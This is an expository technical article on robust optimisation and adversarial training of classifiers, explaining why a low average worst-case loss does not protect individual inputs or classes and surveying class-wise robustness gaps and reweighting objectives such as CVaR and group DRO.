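# Robust optimisation and the risk of a single input: why a low average worst-case loss may not protect a particular case

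## Average risk, worst-case risk and the risk of one input

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematics that seeks decisions that hold up under the worst values uncertain data may take. Machine-learning researchers apply it to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The most widely studied remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and adjust it to handle the attacked inputs better.

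Adversarial training lowers the average worst-case loss over all the inputs a system may receive. An operator may care about a single input, such as a scan, payment or message that has just arrived and that an attacker may already have altered. The risk for that input can be high even when the average is low. Four quantities, all based on the ordinary notion of loss, are easy to confuse here.

### Loss, distribution and risk

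A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". Its behaviour depends on its parameters $\theta$, a long list of numbers chosen during training. A loss function $\ell(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an input $x$ with true label $y$. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which equals 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Training normally uses a smoother loss called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

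Inputs and labels come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which describes the cases the system meets in use. Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$ in full, but developers have a finite set of labelled examples. The average loss on these examples is the empirical risk, and the expected loss over $\mathcal{D}$ is the population risk. If the examples are new to the model, the empirical risk is an estimate of the population risk. For example, a model that mislabels 50 of 1,000 new examples has an empirical risk of 0.05 under 0-1 loss, and its population risk is probably close to that.

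This estimate assumes that future inputs will follow the same pattern as the examples. An attacker who alters inputs breaks the assumption.

### Constraints that hold for every value

Robust optimisation dealt with a similar difficulty before neural networks became common. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, trace the first published study to 1973. Robust optimisation needs only an uncertainty set, which is a list or region of values that the planner chooses to take into account, whereas stochastic optimisation, the main alternative, needs the probability distribution of the uncertain data. In the basic version of robust optimisation, the constraints are "hard", meaning that they must hold for every value in the set, but the planner takes no responsibility for values outside it.

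For example, a lorry that may carry 990 kg can take 99 crates of 10 kg each. If the planner knows only that the crates share a common weight between 9 and 11 kg, the load must stay within the limit for every weight in that interval, which gives infinitely many constraints. The constraint at 11 kg is enough to guarantee the rest, because the load is heaviest there, so the planner loads 90 crates and gives up nine for safety. Gorissen and colleagues call replacing the infinitely many constraints with this one the worst-case reformulation.

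Where no such shortcut exists, they recommend what they call the adversarial approach. The planner solves the problem for a few scenarios, searches for the scenario in which the solution violates the constraints most, adds it to the list and solves again. Adversarial training works in much the same way.

### The adversarial training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

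$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker takes an input $x$ with true label $y$ and picks the change $\delta$, from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, that raises the loss most. The expectation averages these worst losses over the distribution. The developer then looks for the parameters that minimise this average.

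The set $\mathcal{S}$ is part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker may change, know and choose. For images, a common choice lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The choice of set can change accuracy considerably. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, tested a malware classifier that used 76 yes-or-no features of a program. Its accuracy was 69% on unaltered programs, 53% when the attacker could alter one feature, and 42% when the attacker could alter four.

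In practice, developers only approximate the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point among the allowed changes, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves back into the allowed set if necessary, and repeats. They then updated the parameters on the altered inputs. To test how reliable the search was, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They acknowledged that an isolated, much worse change could still exist.

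The adversarial training objective resembles classical robust optimisation only in how it treats each input. It uses the worst loss over every allowed change to that input, just as the lorry planner considers every weight. Training then minimises the average of these worst-case losses, so a gain on one input can offset a failure on another. A hard constraint would instead require the worst loss of every input to stay below some limit.

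### Four quantities side by side

The table shows how the quantities differ. A capital letter stands for a random draw, $f_\theta(x)$ is the label the model gives to $x$, and $x'$ is the observed input, which is the input the system receives, whether or not it has been altered.

| Quantity | Formula | What its value depends on, besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Population risk | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\ell(\theta,x,y)$ | The distribution |
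| Population adversarial risk | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ | The distribution and the allowed changes |
| Robust loss of one known example | $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ | The original input, its true label and the allowed changes |
| Probability of error given an observed input | $\mathbb{P}\big(Y\neq f_\theta(x') \mid X'=x'\big)$ | The distribution and the attacker's actual behaviour |

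The population adversarial risk is the average of the robust losses. It is never smaller than the population risk, because the allowed changes include leaving the input as it is.

Calculating the robust loss for an example requires its original and its true label. Developers have both for their test data, but an operator lacks the true label, which the model is meant to predict, and may also lack the original. The operator wants to know the fourth quantity, the chance that the model's answer to this particular input is wrong.

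### Why the fourth quantity needs an attacker

Bayes' rule shows what the fourth quantity requires. Write $p(x,y)$ for the probability of an original input and its label, and $q(x' \mid x,y)$ for the probability that the attacker turns that original into $x'$. Then, for inputs that take separate values,

$$\mathbb{P}(Y=y \mid X'=x') = \frac{\sum_x p(x,y)\,q(x'\mid x,y)}{\sum_{x,\tilde y} p(x,\tilde y)\,q(x'\mid x,\tilde y)}.$$

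The probability of error is 1 minus this value for the label the model returned. The term $q$ is the attacker's strategy, which neither the model nor the clean data determines.

#### Example: one message, three strategies

A spam filter handles 10,000 messages. Ninety are legitimate messages with identical wording, which the filter correctly accepts. Another hundred are spam messages that their senders could reword to match those ninety exactly. The filter labels the rest correctly, and no attacker can change that.

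If the spammers never reword anything, every message with this wording is legitimate and the probability of error is 0. If they reword one in ten of their messages, 10 of the 100 messages that arrive with this wording are spam, and the probability is 10%. If they reword all hundred of their messages, the probability is 100 out of 190, or about 53%.

The filter, the message on the screen and the set of allowed changes are the same in all three cases. The population adversarial risk is also the same. It is 1% because an attacker can break 100 of the 10,000 messages, whether or not anyone tries. So a filter can be wrong more often than right about a message that has arrived, even if an attacker can break only 1% of its inputs.

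A threat model that lists only the allowed changes is therefore enough to define the second and third quantities, where the maximum replaces the attacker's strategy. To define the fourth, it must also describe how the attacker chooses, at least in probabilities. Gallego and colleagues do this by modelling the attacker's aims and beliefs, with uncertainty about both, and simulating the resulting attacks. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, use a more general "channel", a probability distribution over altered inputs for each original. It may be random noise, a known attack with randomised settings, a mixture of attacks or a trained generator. Each choice is an assumption about the attacker, and a different assumption can give a different probability for the same observed input.

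Under 0-1 loss, the probability of error averaged over all observed inputs still cannot exceed the population adversarial risk, whatever strategy the attacker follows within the allowed changes. In the example, when the attacker rewords every spam message, the average is exactly 1%, and all of that error falls on the messages with one particular wording.

### What 70% robust accuracy means for one input

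Under 0-1 loss the population adversarial risk has a simple meaning. The worst loss of an input is 1 if some allowed change leads to a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the share of ones, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(X+\delta)\neq Y\}\Big] = \mathbb{P}\big(\text{some } \delta\in\mathcal{S} \text{ gives } f_\theta(X+\delta)\neq Y\big).$$

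Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines robust risk as the right-hand side. This risk is exactly the share of breakable inputs, including those the model mislabels without any attack.

Testers usually report the complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Suppose a tester attacks 10,000 inputs and the model keeps the right label on 7,000. Robust accuracy is 70%, and an attacker can break the other 3,000. Each input has a robust loss of either 0 or 1, and the percentage doesn't show which inputs are breakable. For example, two models could both score 70% and have no breakable inputs in common.

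The tester has a list of the 3,000 breakable inputs because they attacked each test input using its true label. That list covers only the test set. For a new input drawn at random from the same distribution, 30% is a fair estimate of the chance that it is breakable. The estimate no longer applies once someone knows more about the input, or once an attacker chooses the starting input.

Even the 3,000 is a minimum, because a better search may still find a successful attack on an input that earlier attacks failed to change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is in general intractable, and that attacks give only an upper bound on it. Certificates give a lower bound by proving, for a single input, that no allowed change alters the prediction. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports upper bounds from a standard set of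 four attacks.

Real figures are not far from the worked case. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. Mean robust accuracy across 98 models was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, so under attack it mislabels about one image in four. Its accuracy on untouched images was 93.6%, which means that it mislabels about 6% of images with no attacker present and attacks add roughly another 18%.

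### Losses other than 0 and 1

For a general loss, the average is no longer a share of inputs, but it still limits one. Markov's inequality states that for any non-negative loss and any threshold $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ell(\theta,X+\delta,Y)\ge t\Big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ell(\theta,X+\delta,Y)\Big].$$

This holds because inputs with a robust loss of at least $t$ contribute at least $t$ times their share to the average, and the remaining inputs contribute at least zero.

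If the population adversarial risk is 0.1, measured in cross-entropy, at most about 14% of inputs are breakable. A model that returns a wrong label has given the true label a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and 0.1/0.69 is about 0.14. But an average of 0.1 is a weak guarantee for any particular input. Among 10,000 equally likely inputs, one could have a robust loss of 1,000 and the rest zero, and the average would still be 0.1.

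Mądry and colleagues write that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. This is true for an input whose own robust loss is small enough. It is also true for the whole distribution, apart from cases of zero probability, when the average robust loss is zero. When the average is above zero, it limits how many inputs an attacker can break but doesn't identify which ones. The average for their own CIFAR-10 network was well above zero, since the network had 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

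### Kinds of defence and kinds of attacker

A static defence is a model whose developers fix its parameters and procedure before any test input arrives. A per-input, or targeted, defence does separate work for one input, before or after the attack.

Robust optimisation has a similar division between "here and now" decisions, which the planner makes before the data are known, and "wait and see" decisions, which the planner can adjust to the data. Gorissen and colleagues note that "wait and see" decisions do at least as well in the worst case as "here and now" ones. The comparison applies only partly, because the lorry planner who waits can eventually weigh the crates, while a defender who waits sees an input that the attacker may already have altered. The leaderboard figures above are also of little use for judging per-input defences, because RobustBench excludes classifiers that run an optimisation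 loop when they make a prediction, on the grounds that no standard attack tests them reliably.

A defence-aware attacker knows the whole defence, including what it does at test time, and optimises against it. An oblivious attacker optimises only against the undefended model.

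## Why minimising the average leaves some inputs unprotected

Without an attacker, minimising the average error need not leave any input worse off. Suppose that developers have unlimited data and can choose any classifier, however complicated. The population risk under 0-1 loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\,\mathbb{P}(Y\neq f(X)\mid X)\,\big],$$

and the label that the classifier gives to one input has no effect on the error at any other. The developers can therefore pick the most probable label for each input separately. If 80% of the messages with a certain wording are spam, the best label for that wording is "spam", whatever happens elsewhere. This choice gives the lowest possible error at every input. A classifier that does worse at any input with positive probability also has a higher average, so minimising the average and minimising the error at each input come to the same thing.

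Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, call this property pointwise optimality and point out that adversarial losses lack it. An input's robust loss depends on the labels the classifier gives to everything the attacker can turn that input into, and the attacker may be able to turn other inputs into some of the same things. If so, developers can't choose the classifier's output for each input separately. They also never have unlimited capacity, the freedom to choose any classifier. Either problem can force them to accept a higher loss on one input to lower the loss on others.

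### When the classifier is too simple

Suppose three inputs lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. Their true labels are A, B and A, and their probabilities, or masses, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.4. The developers can only use single-threshold classifiers, which give one label to everything below some number and one label to everything above it.

Every such classifier fails on at least one point, because the labels change twice along the line and a single threshold allows only one change. The best one labels inputs below 0.5 as A and those above as B. It protects the points at 0 and 1 but mislabels the point at 2, for a population adversarial risk of 0.1. Labelling everything A would protect the point at 2 but fail on the point at 1, for a risk of 0.3. Labelling inputs below 1.5 as B and those above as A would also protect the point at 2 but fail on the point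 at 0, for a risk of 0.6.

The points at 0 and 2 are equally hard to classify, since they are mirror images of each other and differ only in mass. The chosen classifier mislabels the point at 2 even without an attack, so the attacker is not the cause.

A slightly richer classifier, with two thresholds, removes the conflict. The attacker can move the first point anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, the second between 0.6 and 1.4, and the third between 1.6 and 2.4. These ranges don't overlap, so thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 protect all three points. A local model, fitted at test time to the neighbourhood of the observed input, would also protect them. If the system receives 1.8, for example, a single threshold at 1.5 is enough to label it correctly.

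Limited capacity can also leave a classifier with a weakness that ordinary tests don't detect. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that minimising ordinary risk over a restricted family of classifiers can produce one with low population risk but high adversarial risk.

### When altered inputs overlap

In a simple example, one input is at 0, with label A and probability 0.9, and the other is at 1, with label B and probability 0.1. The attacker can move each by up to 0.6, so the first can land anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 and the second from 0.4 to 1.6. An observed input between 0.4 and 0.6 could have come from either.

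Whatever label the classifier gives to 0.5, the attacker can cause an error on one of the two points. If the label is A, the attacker moves the point at 1 there, and if it is B, the point at 0. More capacity, more data or a local model can't help, because the classifier can't tell from the observed input which point the attacker moved.

Without an attacker, a threshold at 0.5 classifies both points correctly. Under attack it fails on both, since the point at 0 can move to 0.6 and the point at 1 can move to 0.4, so its population adversarial risk is 1. Moving the threshold to 0.7 lowers the risk to 0.1, the minimum. Minimising the average therefore fully protects the heavier point, which accounts for 90% of inputs, but leaves the remaining 10% as vulnerable as before.

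As with the spam filter, the chance of error for an observed input of 0.5 depends on the attacker's strategy. The classifier answers A, which is wrong 10% of the time if the attacker always moves both points to 0.5, and every time if the attacker moves only the point at 1.

Two examples with different labels conflict in this way if the distance between them is at most twice the allowed change. For the usual image attack of 8 steps per pixel, two photographs conflict only if they differ by at most 16 steps at every pixel. That is probably rare for photographs of different things, so limited capacity and limited data are more likely explanations for most failures on images. Overlap matters more when the attacker can make large changes, as with the spam messages that senders could reword to match legitimate ones exactly.

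### The first measurements by class

Real networks have too many inputs for anyone to work out the trade-offs by hand, so researchers usually compare classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained two PreAct-ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, one on ordinary images and one adversarially. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has the same number of images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. The table gives both networks' error rates for the two classes with the highest errors in ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

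| Class | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

Averaged over all ten classes, the adversarially trained network had an error of 15.5% without an attack and 56.4% under attack. (Elsewhere the paper puts the cat error without an attack at 32.8% or 33.8%.)

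As in the overlap example, ordinary training left every class equally exposed, while adversarial training protected some far more than others. Adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 65.7 percentage points for cars but by only 17.3 for cats. On unaltered images, error rose most for cats, roughly tripling, so someone submitting an unaltered photograph of a cat would be better off with the ordinary network.

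Whether the gap on unaltered images widened depends on how one measures it. The difference in error rate between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points with adversarial training, but the network mislabelled cats about six times as often as cars both before and after. Xu and colleagues ask whether the larger gap is just a by-product of lower overall accuracy, and they turn to theory for an answer.

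In the preregistered study *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how far accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class fell below the average. On unaltered images, the gap was about 9 percentage points after ordinary training and about 30 after adversarial training. They then varied the dataset, architecture and optimisation method, and compared how far each class was above or below the average in each network, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. On CIFAR-10, the same classes did badly almost regardless of the architecture or optimiser. Similarity was above 0.93 between all the architectures, and above 0.97 when only the optimiser or its settings changed.

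*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) extended the comparison to six datasets. The largest gap in robust accuracy between two classes was 40 to 50 points on four of them, including CIFAR-10, and up to 80 points on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It was 6 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which overall robust accuracy exceeded 95%.

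### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Large gaps in robust accuracy between classes persist, at least in small networks. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports robust accuracy of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the same architecture trained with slightly softened labels had an average robust accuracy of 52.12%, but only 24.2% and 30.9% on the two hardest classes.

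In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) adversarially trained a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet for ten more passes through the data and measured the mean and standard deviation of its error across the 1,000 classes. Under attack, the original network had a mean error of 94.06% and a standard deviation of 4.71 points, so it was weak on almost every class. Adversarial training lowered the mean to 70.32% but raised the standard deviation to 15.77 points. On unaltered images, the standard deviation rose much less, from 15.65 to 17.78 points, while the mean error rose from 20.87% to 32.17%. Most of the new inequality therefore comes from adversarial training protecting some classes and not others.

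#### The GF-Score

These studies measure robustness by attacking the network. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, use the network's confidence instead. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, write $p_j(x)$ for the confidence the network assigns to class $j$. The score of the image is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),\;0\Big\}.$$

If the network gives the true label a confidence of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the margin is 0.5 and the score is about 0.63. If it predicts the wrong label, the score is 0. Shah and colleagues take this formula from an earlier method, the GREAT Score, and treat the score as a certified lower bound on the size of the change an attacker needs. They average the scores within each class. The average of these class scores, weighted by class size, equals the overall score.

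They applied the method to 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dog in the other four. In two of the ImageNet models, at least one class scored 0.000. A class can score that low only if, before any attack, the network already mislabels nearly all of the class's images or barely gets them right.

The scores are more reliable for ranking classes within a model than for measuring distances. They depend on a temperature setting, which rescales the confidences without changing any predicted label. One model scores 0.086 at one temperature and 0.235 at another, although the same changes to an input would fool it at both. The scores also have sampling error. Shah and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 images per class, the ten CIFAR-10 class scores are all within 0.069 of their true values, with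 95% probability. For ImageNet's test set, which has 50 images per class, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.41.

Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap, 0.11, has an overall score of 0.105, and the one with the largest gap, 0.43, has an overall score of 0.488. The second model's worst class scores 0.218, higher than the first model's best class, at 0.158. Relative to the overall score, the gap is smaller in the second model. The two models also have nearly the same robust accuracy when testers actually attack them, 73.66% and 72.91%, so much of the difference in their scores, and therefore in their gaps, may come from how confident the networks are.

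### Why some classes do worse

In the two examples on a line, the point with the least mass was left unprotected. A difference in mass can't explain the results on CIFAR-10, where every class is the same size.

Xu and colleagues propose that adversarial training favours classes that are already easier to classify. They analyse two equally common classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres, with one cloud more spread out than the other. The classifier must separate them with a straight line. Some inputs from the spread-out class fall on the wrong side of any reasonable line, so this class is harder to classify.

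An attacker pushes each input towards the line. Minimising the error under attack is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary error with the two centres closer together. Xu and colleagues prove that the best line for the closer centres is nearer to the spread-out class than the line from ordinary training is. They illustrate this with centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5. For those values, the calculated errors of the two best lines are as follows.

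| | Best line without an attacker | Best line under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out class, no attack | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Compact class, no attack | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Spread-out class, under attack | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Compact class, under attack | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Average, under attack | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The average error under attack falls slightly, as intended, but the spread-out class becomes easier to attack than before. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the growing gap. The effect is tiny next to the 23.5 points that cats lost on unaltered images, so the calculation supports the direction of the shift but gives little evidence of its size in a real network.

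A second explanation is that some classes are close to others. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cat images and four non-animal classes such as vehicles. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first case and the highest in the second. How hard a class is therefore depends on the other classes it must be distinguished from. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others and showed no correlation with the class's spread, which counts against spread as the main cause. However, Lee and colleagues measured those distances inside an adversarially trained network, so some of the correlation with distance may arise because training pushes apart the classes it handles well.

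The errors fit this explanation. When Zhi and colleagues attacked a network, most of its errors were confusions among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. Benz and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 families. Their network often confused one kind of person with another but hardly ever confused people with reptiles.

The third proposed cause is that all classes share one set of parameters, so an adjustment that helps with cats also changes how the network handles dogs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examined features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. Networks learned more of these features early in adversarial training, until they were most robust. As training continued and they began to overfit, they relied more on features specific to one class. A feature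 shared by cats and dogs can separate them from lorries but does little to separate them from each other, so heavy reliance on shared features would leave similar classes exposed. This last point is an inference, because the paper's finding is about how networks learn, not about the size of the gaps between classes.

These causes can work together. Benz and colleagues found similar results across architectures, which suggests that the data largely determine which classes do badly. Shared parameters help explain why the network can't simply treat the difficult classes separately, and an objective that counts every example equally does not favour them. Developers can give weak classes more weight in the objective, though this often lowers average accuracy.

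### What class figures hide about a single image

The robust error for a class is still an average over its images. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it was 82.7% for cats and 34.3% for cars. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so about 173 cat images withstood the attack and 343 car images did not. Those cat images were better protected than those car images, even though cats were by far the less robust class.

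The ImageNet figures from Amerehi and Healy can be used to estimate how much of the variation in error under attack depends on an image's class. Each attacked image either keeps its correct label or does not. With a mean error of 0.7032, the variance of this outcome across all images is 0.7032 × 0.2968, or about 0.209. The variance between class averages is 0.1577 squared, or about 0.025. Class therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation, and the other 88% is between images of the same class. The true class share is probably a little lower, because chance differences between samples of 50 images also make class averages vary.

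A class's robust accuracy on training images may not carry over to new images. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, compared the robust accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class on training and test images for the same network. The weakest class on the test images was not the weakest on the training images, so a developer who looked only at the training images would have misidentified it.

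Even an accurate robust accuracy figure for each class is hard to apply to a new input, because the operator doesn't know the input's true class. The operator sees only the label the network returns, which an attacker may have changed. If the network returns "dog", the robust accuracy for dogs applies only if the picture is of a dog. It could instead be an altered picture of a cat, the class on which attacks succeed most often.

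## Training objectives that move protection between inputs

Developers can protect weak inputs better by changing what training minimises. The opposite extreme from the plain average would be to minimise the largest robust loss of any example. Most proposals lie between the two, and one formula covers many of them. Write $L_i(\theta)$ for the robust loss of training example $i$, and give each example a weight $q_i$. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The developer then solves

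$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q\in Q}\;\sum_i q_i\,L_i(\theta).$$

The inner maximum shifts weight towards examples with high losses, and the set $Q$ limits how far the weights can move. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation, because changing the weights has the same effect as changing the distribution of inputs. Each $L_i$ already includes the attack on that example.

Suppose eight of ten examples have a robust loss of 0.1, the ninth has a loss of 1.0 and the tenth 2.0. Class A contains the last two and three of the others, and class B contains the remaining five.

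| Objective | Weights allowed | Value | Value after a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/10 each | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Worst class | Any division between the classes, equal within each | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | At most 1/2 each | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Maximum | Any | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The last column gives the values after a change to the classifier that cuts the highest loss to 1.5 but raises each of the eight lowest to 0.2. A developer who minimises the average would reject this change, but it is an improvement under any of the other three objectives.

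### The maximum and the worst fraction

Minimising the maximum robust loss gives the strongest guarantee. If the maximum is 0.5, no training example has a robust loss above 0.5. This bound is the hard constraint of classical robust optimisation, applied to every example. In each training step, the developer attacks all the examples and updates the parameters on the one with the highest resulting loss.

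The maximum loss depends only on the worst example, so a single mislabelled photograph can keep it high whatever else improves. If the altered versions of two inputs with different labels overlap, the maximum 0-1 loss is 1 for every classifier, and one that protects 90% of inputs scores no better than one that protects none.

A softer choice is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses, known in finance as conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

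$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold $t$ separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses from the rest. In the example, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $t=1$, the average excess over the threshold is 0.1, so the value is $1 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.5$. In a training step, the developer attacks a batch of examples, sorts their losses and updates the parameters using only the highest fraction $\alpha$.

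CVaR limits the average loss even of groups that nobody has named. If the worst fifth of the examples has a mean loss of 1.5, no set containing at least a fifth of them can have a higher mean. The guarantee for a single example is weaker. Among ten examples, the two highest losses would add up to 3.0, so one example could have a loss of 3.0 if the other nine had none. A smaller $\alpha$ tightens this limit, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the CVaR of ten losses is their maximum.

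### The worst class

Group distributionally robust optimisation requires the developer to name the groups in advance. For image classifiers the groups are usually the classes. With $R_k(\theta)$ for the average robust loss of class $k$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_k\; R_k(\theta).$$

In a typical training step, the developer attacks a batch, increases the weight of each class according to its loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the parameters using the weighted sum of the class losses. Two adversarial training methods, WAT and CFOL, work in roughly this way.

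If the worst class has an average loss of 0.66, the overall average stays at or below 0.66 for any mixture of classes. This helps if the mixture changes after training, for example because most attacked images turn out to be cats. But in the example, the class with the 0.66 average includes an input with a loss of 2.0. The worst-class loss also depends on how the developer groups the inputs. If the two high losses fell in different classes, it would be 0.48, although no individual loss had changed.

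Zhi and colleagues propose a compromise between the average and the worst class, which they call class optimal distribution adversarial training, or CODAT. The class weights $p_k$ may move away from equality only by a limited amount $\eta$, measured by the chi-squared divergence. With $K$ classes, the limit is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(p_k-1/K)^2}{1/K}\le\eta.$$

They show that the inner maximum then has a closed form, so the developer can minimise

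$$\overline{R}+\sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

where $\overline{R}$ and $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ are the mean and variance of the class losses. In the two-class example, the losses are 0.66 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.28. If $\eta$ is 0.25, the objective is 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.52, which corresponds to weights of 3/4 for class A and 1/4 for class B.

Putting all the weight on one of ten classes would require an $\eta$ of 9. Zhi and colleagues typically use a value below 1, because larger values often make training fail. Their formula is exact only when no weight is negative. It gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ standard deviations below the mean, and training would then favour a higher loss on that class.

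### When reweighting leaves the classifier unchanged

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that when only a divergence limits the weights, the classifier with the lowest average 0-1 error also has the lowest error under the worst allowed weights. Adding the inner maximum therefore need not change which classifier the developer should choose.

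The reason is that every loss is either 0 or 1. The worst weights simply move as much weight as possible from correct examples to errors, and how much they can move depends only on the share of errors, $e$. Under the chi-squared limit, the worst weighted error is

$$e+\sqrt{\eta\,e(1-e)},$$

up to a ceiling of 1. With $\eta=0.25$, an average error of 10% becomes 25%, and 20% becomes 40%. The worst weighted error rises with the average error until it reaches the ceiling, where classifiers tie. So the ranking of classifiers never reverses. The same argument applies to robust 0-1 loss.

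This result doesn't hold when the weights apply to whole groups, because they then can't separate errors from correct answers within a group. Suppose there are two groups of 50 inputs. One classifier makes 10 errors, all in the second group, and another makes 6 errors in each group. The first has the lower average error (10% against 12%), so it also does better under any divergence limit on single examples, but the second has the lower worst-group error (12% against 20%). Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of structure, in which the weights can change only for whole categories that the developer specifies.

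Cross-entropy takes many values, so reweighting examples changes the trained network. But the best classifier for the new objective is also the best for the old one, so if the aim is to reduce the number of breakable inputs, any benefit must come from how training proceeds.

### Reweighting single examples

Adversarial training protects some images more than others, just as it does with classes. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, measured the vulnerability of each CIFAR-10 training image as the increase in loss that an attack causes. During training, the average adversarial loss fell, but the most vulnerable tenth of the images became more vulnerable. When the network was at its most robust, an attack within the usual limit could still make it misclassify about 20% of the training images. About half withstood changes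 twice as large in the direction the attack had found, which is more protection than the threat model requires.

The direct remedy is to multiply each example's loss by its own weight. Geometry-aware reweighting, or GAIRAT, sets each weight by counting the steps of projected gradient descent needed to make the network mislabel the example. The fewer the steps, the closer the example is to the decision boundary and the more weight it gets. The method offers no guarantee for any example. Its weights also depend on the attack used for the count, so an example that this attack fails to break gets little weight, even if a stronger attack could break it.

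In tests reported in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022), GAIRAT looked somewhat better than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an average error under attack of 49.2% rather than 52.9% and a worst-class error of 79.3% rather than 81.2%. However, those tests also used projected gradient descent. Li and Spratling, citing two earlier studies, write that weighting the loss directly makes a network overfit the attack used in training and creates a false sense of security. The claims for geometry-aware reweighting are therefore doubtful wherever they rest on projected gradient descent alone.

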